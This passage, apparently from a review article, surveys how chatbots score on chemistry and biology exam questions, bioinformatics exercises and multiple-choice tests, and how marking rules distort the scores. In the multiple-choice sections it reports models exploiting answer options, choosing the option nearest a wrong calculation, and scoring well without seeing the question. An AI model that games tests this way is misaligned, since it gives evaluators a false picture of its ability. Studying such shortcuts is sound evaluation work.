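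One of the Set A problems is a version of the Hofmann rearrangement, which removes a carbon atom from an amide. The amide's nitrogen first gains a chlorine atom. A carbon group then moves from the neighbouring carbon to the nitrogen as the chlorine leaves, producing an intermediate called an isocyanate. GPT-5 got lost tracking the individual ions. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, missed the rearrangement and treated the reaction as if water simply split the amide. In another problem, GPT-5 stopped after adding a proton to the starting material, although that step only prepares the molecule to react.

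At all three levels, Gemini 3 Pro was least accurate at placing eliminations, in which a molecule loses a small part of itself, and rearrangements. When it had to give the whole pathway and the product, it got 1.5% of eliminations and 1.3% of rearrangements right, compared with 17.3% of additions. When it was given the molecule from the previous step, it got 35.4% of eliminations and 30.4% of rearrangements right. Dang and colleagues infer that many errors come from putting a long sequence together rather than from failing to recognise a single step.

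The metric probably understates the models' ability. Chemists often skip obvious steps, so two correct mechanisms can have different lengths. Dang and colleagues tried to allow for this by checking only important intermediates and merging trivial proton transfers. Even so, a model they trained got 59% of these intermediates right but did worse than the untrained version on whole pathways because it wrote too many steps. They acknowledge that exact matching may give too little credit to plausible alternatives. The comparison between the two models is also not quite neutral, because Gemini 3 Pro helped extract the answer key from the workbook's figures before experts corrected it.

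### Calculations

*QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 chemistry problems with numerical answers. About 100 come from university textbooks, and the rest come from older tests, including *SciBench* and MMLU. *QCBench* tested 24 models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 46.8% over the seven subfields. The table shows all 24 models' averages.

| Subfield | Problems | Average accuracy |
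|---|---|---|
| Inorganic | 46 | 51.1% |
| Physical | 187 | 35.0% |
| Quantum | 39 | 35.0% |
| General | 16 | 30.4% |
| Biochemistry and organic | 25 | 29.8% |
| Polymer | 12 | 27.1% |
| Analytical | 25 | 25.3% |

Inorganic chemistry's lead is probably real. The order of the small groups is much less certain, because a single problem changes the score by 8 points in polymer chemistry and 6 in general chemistry. Xie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that analytical chemistry is hard because its problems combine several steps of calculation with knowledge of laboratory procedure, as in a titration.

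The marking rule affects measured accuracy more than the subfield does. When the researchers gradually loosened the numerical tolerance, o3's accuracy rose from about 42% to over 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 33% to 66%. Many of the answers marked wrong were therefore close to the key. Some of these will differ only through rounding or a slightly different value for a constant, which a lecturer would accept. Others may contain real mistakes that have little effect on the result. The true accuracy of o3 is probably between its two figures.

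Strict grading can also miss errors. In one problem about the free energy of splitting a protein pair, the answer key gives 34.2, but the model Grok-4 answered −34.2. Xie and colleagues' automatic verifier accepted this answer, which they treat as a sensible allowance. But the sign determines whether the process tends to happen by itself, so many lecturers would deduct marks. Xie and colleagues also argue that a model is good at correcting itself if it scores higher with the verifier than with approximate matching. This does not follow, because the verifier only grades finished answers.

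*ChemPro*, whose questions are at school level, scores each numerical answer in two ways. Exact marking requires the same number as the answer key. Tolerant marking accepts an answer that differs from the key by at most 10% of the average of the two numbers, so if the key is 2.00, anything from about 1.81 to 2.21 passes. The two scores are meant to separate models that understand the problem from models that also calculate precisely. However, a fixed percentage does not suit every quantity. A pH of 5.5 passes when the key is 5.0, even though the two solutions differ in acidity by a factor of about three.

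The hardest part of *ChemPro* comes from India's engineering entrance exam. On that part, models averaged 60% in biochemistry, 52% in physical chemistry, 48% in inorganic chemistry and 46% in organic chemistry with tolerant marking. Most of the models tested were small, downloadable ones from 2024 and early 2025. *ChemPro* reports frequent errors in unit conversion and arithmetic, even when the model had set up the problem correctly.

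Two of the failures that *ChemPro* prints are not clear-cut. One problem is to calculate the moles of electrons in 2 moles of fluoride ions. The key gives 2.0, and the model answered 1.2044 × 10²⁴, which is the number of particles in 2 moles. A fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the natural answer is 20 moles. The key seems to count only the one electron that gives the ion its charge. The model did the same but reported the number of electrons instead of moles, so both the key and the model are wrong. Faulty keys are not unusual in chemistry, and reviewers also found them in Humanity's Last Exam.

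The other failure was on a standard organic chemistry question about which alkene forms from 2-iodo-3,3-dimethylbutane. The model chose 3,3-dimethyl-2-butene, which cannot exist because its third carbon would need five bonds. A student can catch this kind of mistake by drawing the molecule and counting the bonds. But the question is also faulty. It describes tert-butanol as a bulky base, but the answer key is based on tert-butoxide, and with the alcohol alone the reaction could well take a different course.

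### General chemistry exams

Chatbots do best on multiple-choice questions that cover general chemistry. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 473 four-option questions from US olympiad exams held between 1999 and 2025. The exams are for school students, but much of the material also appears in a first-year university course. GPT-5 scored 93.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.0% and GPT-4o 48.6%. These are not text-only results, because each question includes an image, such as a table, a graph or a molecular structure. The exams are public, and many of the questions may have been in the models' training data. OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on a separate set of multiple-choice college chemistry questions, which *ChemPro* uses for comparison.

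These scores are much higher than those in *QCBench*, although both tests cover similar material. The answer options explain part of the difference. A model that calculates 0.049 when the correct answer is 0.051 can still pick the right option but may fail a strict comparison of numbers. Tools do not necessarily help with multiple-choice questions. ChemCrow, a system that gave GPT-4o access to chemistry software, scored 68% on the hardest multiple-choice part of *ChemPro*, while GPT-4o alone scored 71%.

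An earlier test, ChemBench, made chatbots' high scores on general chemistry questions well known. Mirza and colleagues released it in 2024 with more than 2,700 questions and had chemists answer some of them. On average, the best models beat the best chemists in the study, although the models were also overconfident. Xie and colleagues list a ChemBench score of 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored only 27% on QCBench. A score on a broad test of chemical knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how well a model calculates. The models and the comparison with chemists are now mainly of historical interest.

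### Question types from most to least reliable

The table ranks the question types by the evidence above. It uses GPT-5's score wherever possible, so that differences between models do not affect the order.

| Rank | Question type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General chemistry with answer options | GPT-5: 93% on olympiad exams |
| 2 | Reading a structure given in SMILES | GPT-5: 92% when rewriting it as an atom list |
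| 3 | Properties of a compound | Reasoning models: about 90% on 20 questions |
| 4 | Structure of a small molecule from NMR data | Three reasoning models: 73% to 94% |
| 5 | Calculations without answer options | o3: 47% with normal marking, over 80% with loose marking |
| 6 | Writing a systematic name or SMILES | GPT-5: 44% for each, at low reasoning effort |
| 7 | A complete reaction mechanism | GPT-5: 10% on fundamental problems |
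| 8 | Structures in difficult multi-step problems | GPT-5: 8% on *ChemInsight* |

The first three places are too close to rank, and calculations could come anywhere from fourth to sixth, depending on how close an answer must be to count as correct. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to the marking rules alone, but part of it is due to the difficulty of the questions. Those in the last row are well above the level of a normal undergraduate exam, and good chemistry students failed most of them too.

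The percentages are out of date. GPT-5 is from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released a few months later, scored more than twice as high on the last two rows. Models from late 2026 are likely to do better again, particularly on the lower half of the table, where there is most room to improve.

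## Where errors occur in biology and biochemistry

Most tests of chatbots in biology use multiple-choice questions written for medical students. The chatbot answers with a letter, so it avoids the difficulties of writing molecular structures, and many questions require only recalling a fact. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 41 such studies, published between January 2022 and August 2025. They cover the sciences that medical students learn before clinical training, such as anatomy, biochemistry and physiology. The meta-analysis uses each chatbot's first attempt at questions in English and excludes questions with images wherever a study reported them separately.

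### Pooled results for biomedical questions

The 41 articles contain 207 accuracy figures for different models and question sets. To combine them, the researchers converted each accuracy p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), took a weighted average and converted the result back to a percentage. Each figure's weight is 1/(v + τ²), where v is the figure's sampling variance and τ² is the variance between studies.

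For 42 correct answers out of 50, v is 1/42 + 1/8, or 0.149. For 420 out of 500, v is 0.015. If τ² were 0.5, the larger set would get only 26% more weight than the smaller one. Small studies can therefore have almost as much influence as large ones. The median number of questions was only 31.

| Models | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2% to 64.3% |
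| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4% to 85.0% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0% to 91.9% |
| Claude 3 to 3.7 | 86.2% | 81.7% to 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.0% | 78.0% to 90.3% |
| Google's Gemini series | 75.5% | 68.0% to 81.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.4% | 54.0% to 81.4% |

Cheverko and colleagues write that the models from GPT-4o to o1 were more than six times as likely as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to answer correctly. However, their figure of 6.36 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 59.3% corresponds to odds of about 1.46 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 6.36 gives 9.3 to 1, or an accuracy of 90%. The chance of a correct answer therefore rose by about half.

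Model version explained about 55% of the variance in the results for OpenAI's models. The researchers also tested whether a set included image questions, whether the questions described a patient, who wrote them, and how easily a model with web access could find them, but none of these explained more than 3%. The small effect of online availability is some evidence that the newer models did not simply look up the answers, though the researchers often had to infer whether a question set was online.

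GPT-4 and the later OpenAI models scored between 83% and 87% in five of the six subjects, including 87% in the anatomical sciences, but 75% in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Cheverko and colleagues suggest that pathology relies heavily on images, which leaves less text for models to learn from, and that its questions often combine several subjects. A simpler explanation may be that more of the pathology studies used GPT-4 rather than newer models. The subject scores combine results from both, so this would lower the pathology score even if its questions were no harder.

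The article gives inconsistent scores for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in anatomy, with 83% in one passage and at most 65% for every subject in another. The higher figure is probably a mistake, because GPT-3.5 scored between 42% and 80% in the separate gross anatomy studies the article cites. The size of the improvement in anatomy is therefore uncertain.

The comparison between companies is also out of date. The newest models in the table are from early 2025, and a Gemini model had the highest score in a genetics test a year later. The Gemini and Copilot figures in the table vary widely between studies.

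### Published and newly written genetics questions

Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, tested whether models do better on questions they may have seen in training. They took 50 four-option questions from Solomon's published exam-preparation book for specialists and wrote 50 new four-option questions. Five models answered all 100 in English and Turkish on February 17 and 18, 2026, with reasoning switched on and instructions to give only a letter.

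| Model | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 199 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 198 | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 195 | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 195 | 97.5% |
| Grok 4 | 190 | 95.0% |

None of the 1,000 responses was a refusal, although chatbots sometimes refuse biology questions for safety reasons. An earlier study co-authored by Solomon found that GPT-3.5 was 68.2% accurate on comparable genetics questions and did better on memorisation than on critical thinking.

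The models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones. Before the test, the researchers decided to treat the two groups as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference stayed within 5 percentage points. The interval ran from 4.1 points in favour of the published questions to 1.3 points in favour of the new ones, so the result met their standard for equivalence.

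That standard is lenient for models that make so few errors. The error rate on published questions was 1.6%, so a disadvantage of 4.1 points would mean a rate of 5.7% on new questions, more than three times as high. Even so, GPT-5.2 answered all the new questions correctly in both languages, so the models did not depend on having seen the exact questions. The new questions still cover standard genetics, which will have appeared many times in other forms in the models' training data.

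Basdemirci and Tassoker (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, got similar results with a different test. They used 233 questions from the 2011 to 2025 exams that Turkish doctors take before specialist training. GPT-5.1 scored 97.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 96.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.1%. On 40 new questions, they scored 100%, 97.5% and 95%, respectively, all within about 2 points of their earlier scores.

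These exams are for doctors, so some of the questions are above undergraduate level. But the high scores suggest that current models can answer factual questions from an undergraduate genetics course very accurately.

### The questions that genetics models missed

In the five-model study, the errors were concentrated in a few questions. All the models answered the same 88 of the 100 questions correctly in both languages. Two questions accounted for 10 of the 23 errors, with five each.

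One of these two questions asks for the smallest human chromosome. The answer is chromosome 21, but all five wrong responses gave chromosome 22. Human chromosomes other than X and Y were meant to be numbered from largest to smallest, and scientists long believed that 22 was the smallest, until DNA sequencing showed that 21 is smaller. The question requires no calculation, so the errors probably come from older or simplified texts that give the wrong answer or make it seem obvious.

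The other question is about the risk of carrying Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease caused by a recessive variant on the X chromosome. A woman with one copy of the variant is usually healthy, but each of her sons has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the disease. The woman in the question has three unaffected sons, and her mother is certainly a carrier. The probability that she is a carrier follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

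1. Before taking her sons into account, the probability that she inherited the variant from her mother is 1/2.
2. If she is a carrier, the probability that all three sons are unaffected is (1/2)³, or 1/8.
3. If she is not a carrier, all three will be unaffected, ignoring the small chance of a new mutation.
4. The probability that she is a carrier with three unaffected sons is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The probability that she is not a carrier and has three unaffected sons is 1/2 × 1 = 8/16.
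5. Only these two cases fit the evidence, so the probability that she is a carrier is (1/16)/(1/16 + 8/16) = 1/9, or about 11%.

A chatbot that leaves out the evidence from the sons will answer 1/2. One that gives the probability of the evidence instead of the probability of being a carrier will answer 1/8, and one that omits the division in the last step will answer 1/16. Each of these wrong values comes from a correct calculation, so the working may look convincing. Finding the risk to her next son would require another factor of 1/2, giving 1/18.

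A student can check the answer by imagining 16 women who each have a carrier mother and three sons. On average, 8 of the women are carriers, and one of those 8 has three unaffected sons. The other 8 all have three unaffected sons. So one of the 9 women with three unaffected sons is a carrier.

All five wrong responses to this question chose the same option, which suggests that the models made the same mistake. The article gives only the option's letter, so it is unclear which step failed. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues see the failure as evidence of a fundamental limitation in carrying out sequences of numerical steps, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from one question, especially since half of the responses were correct.

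The researchers also point out that when a question had more than one wrong response, all of them gave the same answer. There were only five such questions, and some of the agreement is between a model's English and Turkish answers. The published counts imply that a model missed the same question in both languages five times. For the other 13 errors, the same model answered correctly in the other language, so many of them were probably slips rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

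Basdemirci and Tassoker found 14 questions that at least one of their three models answered incorrectly. Ten were missed by only one model and four by all three. The topics ranged from the structure of purines to the signs of Down syndrome on ultrasound, with no clear concentration in one area.

The four questions that all three models missed were about polycythemia vera (a blood disorder), the diagnosis of celiac disease, the genes involved in pancreatic cancer, and the length of a protein. If the models' errors were independent, all three would almost never miss the same question in a set of 233 at these error rates. The models may have learned the same error, or the answer key may be wrong, as reviewers often found in the biology part of Humanity's Last Exam. Basdemirci and Tassoker treated the official key as correct.

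Only the question about protein length requires a calculation. In a simple version, a student has to find how many amino acids a coding sequence of 900 nucleotides specifies. Three nucleotides make one codon, so there are 300 codons. The last is a stop signal, which does not add an amino acid, so the answer is 299. A model that only divides by three will answer 300, and models have more chances to miscount when the question includes parts of the gene outside the coding sequence.

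### Bioinformatics exercises

Exercises that require a long procedure are a harder test than these exams. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used 104 exercises from Rosalind, a website that teaches the computer analysis of DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Each exercise has an exact answer, such as a number or a sequence, and none is multiple choice.

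GPT-5.2 solved 80 of the 104 exercises (77%). GPT-3.5 solved 59, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 57 and Meta's Llama 4 solved 56. GPT-4o solved 49 through a university chat page and 52 through OpenAI's programming interface. The article gives Claude's score as 77% in one place and ranks Claude second in the abstract, but the changes reported by category match 57 correct answers, or 55%.

The differences between the models other than GPT-5.2 were not statistically significant, so their order means little. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5, by far the oldest model, did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exercises have been online for years, so GPT-3.5 may have memorized some of the answers. The way each model responded may also matter, since Rajesh and colleagues mention cases in which a model had the right logic but gave only part of the solution. They do not mention a reasoning setting for any model.

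GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better in the genetics study, where reasoning was turned on and the questions were multiple-choice. A model can therefore recall nearly all the biology an exam covers and still fail many exercises that require processing a sequence. The table shows GPT-5.2's results for most categories.

| Category | Exercises | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Genome analysis | 7 | 100% |
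| RNA and protein translation | 13 | 92% |
| Inheritance and population genetics | 10 | 90% |
| DNA analysis | 7 | 86% |
| Combinatorics and probability | 13 | 83% |
| Genome assembly | 9 | 78% |
| Finding patterns in sequences | 12 | 58% |
| Sequence alignment | 14 | 57% |
| Restriction mapping | 2 | 50% |

Results in the small categories are easy to overinterpret. Rajesh and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 did 14% worse than GPT-3.5 in DNA analysis and 50% worse in restriction mapping (finding where enzymes cut DNA), but each drop is a difference of one exercise. The weakness in sequence alignment is better supported. Every other model solved fewer than half of the 14 alignment exercises, and five of the ten exercises that no model solved were in alignment.

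Alignment means lining up two sequences, with gaps where necessary, so that as many letters as possible match. The standard method fills in a table with a row for each letter of one sequence and a column for each letter of the other. Each entry depends on earlier ones. For sequences of 10 and 6 letters, the table has about 60 entries, and a chatbot that works through it in text and gets each entry right 99% of the time would complete the whole table correctly only 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). A short program can fill in the table without error, and Rosalind users are expected to write one.

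Translating RNA into protein is simpler but can fail in the same way. The cell reads RNA in groups of three letters, starting from AUG. The sequence AUGGCAUGG, for example, divides into AUG, GCA and UGG, which code for methionine, alanine and tryptophan. If a chatbot drops the first letter of the second group, the rest of the sequence becomes CAU and GG. The second amino acid is then histidine, and the third is missing.

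In one Rosalind exercise, the correct protein is MAMAPRTEINSTRING, where each letter stands for an amino acid. GPT-4o described the method correctly and identified the right amino acids in order, but then wrote them out as MAAMAPRTIESTNIRG. When the researchers ran the same model through its API, it seems to have skipped a letter of RNA near the end and produced a protein that was too short.

Rajesh and colleagues tested whether access to a textbook helps. With each question, they gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passages that a search had picked from a bioinformatics textbook. GPT-4o's score fell from 52 to 48 exercises, and Claude's fell from 57 to 55. These drops are too small to show that the textbook did harm, but the lack of improvement suggests that most of the errors came from carrying out the procedure rather than from missing knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the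 search often picked unhelpful passages.

Every model except GPT-3.5 solved the population genetics exercise on disease carriers under the Hardy–Weinberg principle. Such questions need only a few steps, but the answer depends on the wording. In the earlier example of a recessive cancer allele, the answer is 38/400 for healthy carriers but 39/400 for everyone with the allele, because one person in 400 has two copies.

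### Questions that are hard for people

Models tend to do better on questions that people find easy. GPT-5.2 solved all 20 of the Rosalind exercises with the highest success rates among users, and 13 of the 20 with the lowest. This comparison is rough because people choose which exercises to attempt, and only 110 people had tried the least popular one.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 configurations. The 839 questions came from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. Of the questions for which human results were also available, about 81% were answered correctly by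 all 12 configurations.

The correlation between how easy questions were for people and for the models was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the same questions were easiest and hardest for both. In a simulation where models differed from people only by being uniformly better, the correlation was 0.63. Some questions must therefore be hard for models for reasons that do not apply to people. The question about the smallest chromosome may be an example, since a student who has just learned the fact would find it trivial.

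The models did worse on questions with images, even when the researchers supplied the image. When the researchers withheld it, the odds of a correct answer were about one-ninth of the odds for questions without images.

### Biochemistry and pharmacy courses

Older studies of university courses give more detail about topics. *Large Language Models in Biochemistry Education* (Bolgova, Shypilova and Mavrych, 2025) tested four chatbots on 200 questions without images or tables from a medical school's biochemistry exams. Each chatbot answered the whole set five times in August 2024.

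| Chatbot or group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.5% |
| Medical students | 72.8% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64.0% |

The chatbots did best on eicosanoids (signalling molecules made from fatty acids), where all four got every question right. They also averaged above 90% on ketone bodies, on the hexose monophosphate pathway (a route by which cells process sugar) and on how cells release energy. The lowest averages were 58% for haemoglobin and similar proteins, 65% for lipoproteins (the particles that carry fats in the blood) and 66% for the metabolism of fructose and galactose.

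These differences are mostly between chatbots, not topics. Claude answered every question on fructose and galactose correctly, while Gemini answered half of them correctly. GPT-4 scored 42% on haemoglobin, its weakest topic, but Claude's weakest topic was lipoproteins, at 82%. The 200 questions cover 23 topics, or about nine questions per topic, so one question changes a topic's score by about 11 points. The results therefore don't show which topics are hard for a current model.

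Bolgova and colleagues observe that the chatbots mostly succeeded on recall questions and failed on more comprehensive ones, but they do not give separate scores for the two types. The question format may have contributed. All the chatbots except Copilot, which accepted only a few questions at a time, received 50 questions at once and had to produce a list of answers. This leaves little room to work through each question, which matters more when a question has several steps than when it needs a single fact.

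Pharmacy studies give separate scores for recall and applied questions. According to University of Arizona Health Sciences, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 averaged 53 on six pharmacy exams, while students averaged 82. It answered 80% of the recall questions correctly but only 44% of the questions that required applying knowledge. *Evaluating Accuracy and Reproducibility of Large Language Model Performance in Pharmacy Education* (2024) found a smaller gap for GPT-4, which scored 87% on knowledge questions and 67% on skill-based ones.

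*Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* covers 335 questions, of which GPT-4 answered 81% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 62%. Both models, and the downloadable Llama 2, were also less accurate on questions that involved calculation.

All of these models are several generations old. The 2026 genetics results suggest that newer models have closed most of the gap between recall and reasoning on multiple-choice exam questions, because the tests include diagnosis and risk calculation as well as recall. But neither study published separate scores for recall and reasoning, and the remaining errors are too few to compare the two.

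### Biology outside medical courses

A biology degree also covers plants, ecosystems, evolution and the design of experiments. None of the medical or bioinformatics studies reports a separate score for ecology or experimental design. The high scores in those studies may not carry over to these topics, particularly experimental design, where a student may have to propose a control group or explain why a result is ambiguous. A question with four options can only test whether a model recognises a good design.

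The closest evidence on evolution comes from Rosalind's 14 exercises on phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. GPT-5.2 solved about 10 of them, judging by its totals. The exercises mostly involve handling trees as data, so they do not test topics such as natural selection or the formation of species.

*FatPlants 2.0*, a paper on an online database of plant lipid genes, includes a small set of specialist questions on plant fats and oils. The researchers asked each question five times and scored the answers from 0 to 5. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, did best of the models they tried. The topic is much too narrow to show how a chatbot would do in a general botany course.

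In *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA*, Ghinea, Corbeanu and Dumitran (2025) collected about 14,000 Romanian school biology questions from olympiads and from preparation books for medical school entrance exams. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 82% of the single-answer questions from one medical school's book, but only 70% of those from the olympiads. All six of the strongest models did worse on the olympiad questions than on the questions from that book.

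Ghinea and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen more medical material in training, or that the olympiad questions may be harder. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but if the first is right, tests based on medical courses overstate how accurately chatbots answer questions about the rest of biology.

Some of the Romanian questions have several correct options, and a model earns the mark only if it selects all of them and no others. A model with fairly good knowledge can therefore still score low. The best score on these questions was 58.5%, compared with about 3% for guessing.

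Evidence on written explanations is also limited. *Assessment of the efficacy of ChatGPT responses to bacterial species-specific questions* examined how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 mini answered microbiology questions. The answers were generally accurate, and the wording of the question affected their quality more than the earlier conversation did. Questions with precise technical terms got better answers, which puts beginners who do not know the terms at a disadvantage.

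A chatbot can also choose the correct answer but explain it poorly. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology* cites a test on the physiology of the heart and circulation in which GPT-4 answered 83% of questions correctly but explained some of those answers incompletely. Neither 2026 genetics study assessed explanations, although Basdemirci and Tassoker had their models write a short justification for each answer.

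## How the form of a question and its numbers change the score

Most of the high scores in biology come from multiple-choice questions in their published form. A chatbot may be less accurate on the same science when a question comes without options or with different numbers.

### What guessing adds to a score

The earlier formula for blind guessing on four-option questions extends to any number of options. If a model can solve a share p of the questions and each question has c options, its expected score is

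score = p + (1 − p)/c.

A model that can solve 60% of the questions scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. The formula also works in reverse:

p = (score − 1/c)/(1 − 1/c).

A score of 80% corresponds to a p of about 73% with four options and 78% with ten.

However, models have better strategies than blind guessing. They can reject an option with the wrong sign or unit, try each option in the equations, or pick the one closest to their own wrong result. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much such strategies raise scores by giving 27 models questions from 15 tests with and without options. They put the score without options into the first formula as p and subtracted the result from the actual score with options. Any positive difference is a gain that blind guessing cannot explain.

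A model's multiple-choice score was a good guide to its free-response score if it finished reasoning before it received the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view scored much higher than they did without options, and most multiple-choice tests show the options from the start.

### The same questions without options

Three studies from 2026 allow the same calculation for newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 11 models on GPQA Diamond and uses a panel of language models to grade the free responses. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions in late September 2026.

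*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used an existing test of graduate-level atmospheric science with 67 problems, each with ten sets of numbers. The models either chose from four options or wrote a program that calculated the answer. The table leaves out 19 problems with faulty answer keys. Calculated values within 20% of the key count as correct, so near misses do not explain the gap between the two formats.

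| Test and model | Without options | Expected with blind guessing | Actual score with options | Unexplained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | 51% | 63% | 66% | 3 points |
| GPQA Diamond, best model | 77% | 83% | 91% | 8 points |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 | 69% | 77% | 86% | 9 points |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 85% | 97% | 12 points |
| Atmospheric science, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
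| Medical exams, average of 12 models | 51% | 63% | 82% | 19 points |

Blind guessing accounts for most of the average model's gain on GPQA Diamond when answer options are provided. The top score rose by more than guessing can explain, although the top scores with and without options may come from different models.

In atmospheric science, much of the gain from multiple-choice options came from answers that were marked correct despite wrong calculations. A model often calculated the same wrong value with and without options, then chose the nearest option when it had them. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its own value was not on the list. Some problems also ask for several quantities, and the correct letter earned full credit even if the model's program got one of them wrong.

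Faulty answer keys make the gap between scores with and without answer options look larger than it is. On the full test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without, using a 5% tolerance. Removing the faulty problems raised the score with options by 2 points and the score without them by 18. When the key is wrong, a model can still choose it from the options, but without options a model that calculates the right value always loses the mark.

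Some questions also stop having a single correct answer when the options are removed. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a GPQA question about two quantum states. Any energy difference well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts would then be correct, but a grader that compares free responses with the key of 10⁻⁴ would reject the equally correct 10⁻³. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question in their three medical tests without filtering out such cases, so part of their large gap is probably an artefact of this.

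Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had people check which questions still had one definite answer without the options, and removed the rest, which was more than half. On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions that passed, the models' scores still fell by more than 20% without options, and the best model got only about 60% right. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result shows that ambiguous questions don't fully explain the drop.

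Weaker models seem to depend more on answer options. In the medical study, larger models outscored smaller ones from the same developer by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about current news. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11% in free response, and the small GPT-4o mini lost about 22%.

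### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

A more extreme test is to show a model only the answer options, without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three tests, including MMLU and *SuperGPQA*. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 picked the right option 55.7% of the time on ARC, a test of school science.

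One ARC question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini could no longer find the answer this way.

Such shortcuts were less common than more legitimate methods, such as recalling facts about each option or working out the missing question. Among the MMLU answers where a model tried to reconstruct the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 77% of the time when the answer was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. A model that scores well without seeing the question may therefore still have the relevant knowledge.

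Adding more options does not necessarily make it harder to guess the answer without reading the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, which has four options, and 41% on *MMLU-Pro*, most of whose questions have ten. After the correction for guessing, these scores are equivalent to solving about 19% of MMLU and 34% of *MMLU-Pro*. The extra options in *MMLU-Pro* came from GPT-4-Turbo, and machine-written wrong answers may have a recognisable style. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on *MMLU-Pro*, so an ordinary chatbot may not use most of these clues.

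### Test questions in the training data

High scores can also come from contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For 18% of those in science, technology and mathematics, the search results contained much of the question's wording along with the correct answer. This was true of three of the nine college physics questions. The share of questions in a model's training data could be higher or lower, because a page on the web may not be in that data and a short search misses many pages.

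Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds 5.4 points to scores in these subjects. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it directly, by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4. They also found that accuracy fell by an average of 7 points when they described the main subject of a question indirectly instead of naming it. But in this experiment DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, close to blind guessing, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

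Comparing older and newer models can't separate skill from memorisation either, because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen a given test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) instead compares each model's answers to a question in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase. The paper found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed which model scored higher.

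Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that models had memorized medical questions by having them reconstruct the questions from their answer options. The best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions. Balepur and colleagues showed that a model can infer a question from its options, so this rate does not directly measure contamination. When given the options, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, but those questions may have been easier. For every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. This fits the genetics results, where models did almost as well on newly written questions as on published ones.

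### Altered numbers in *SciDA*

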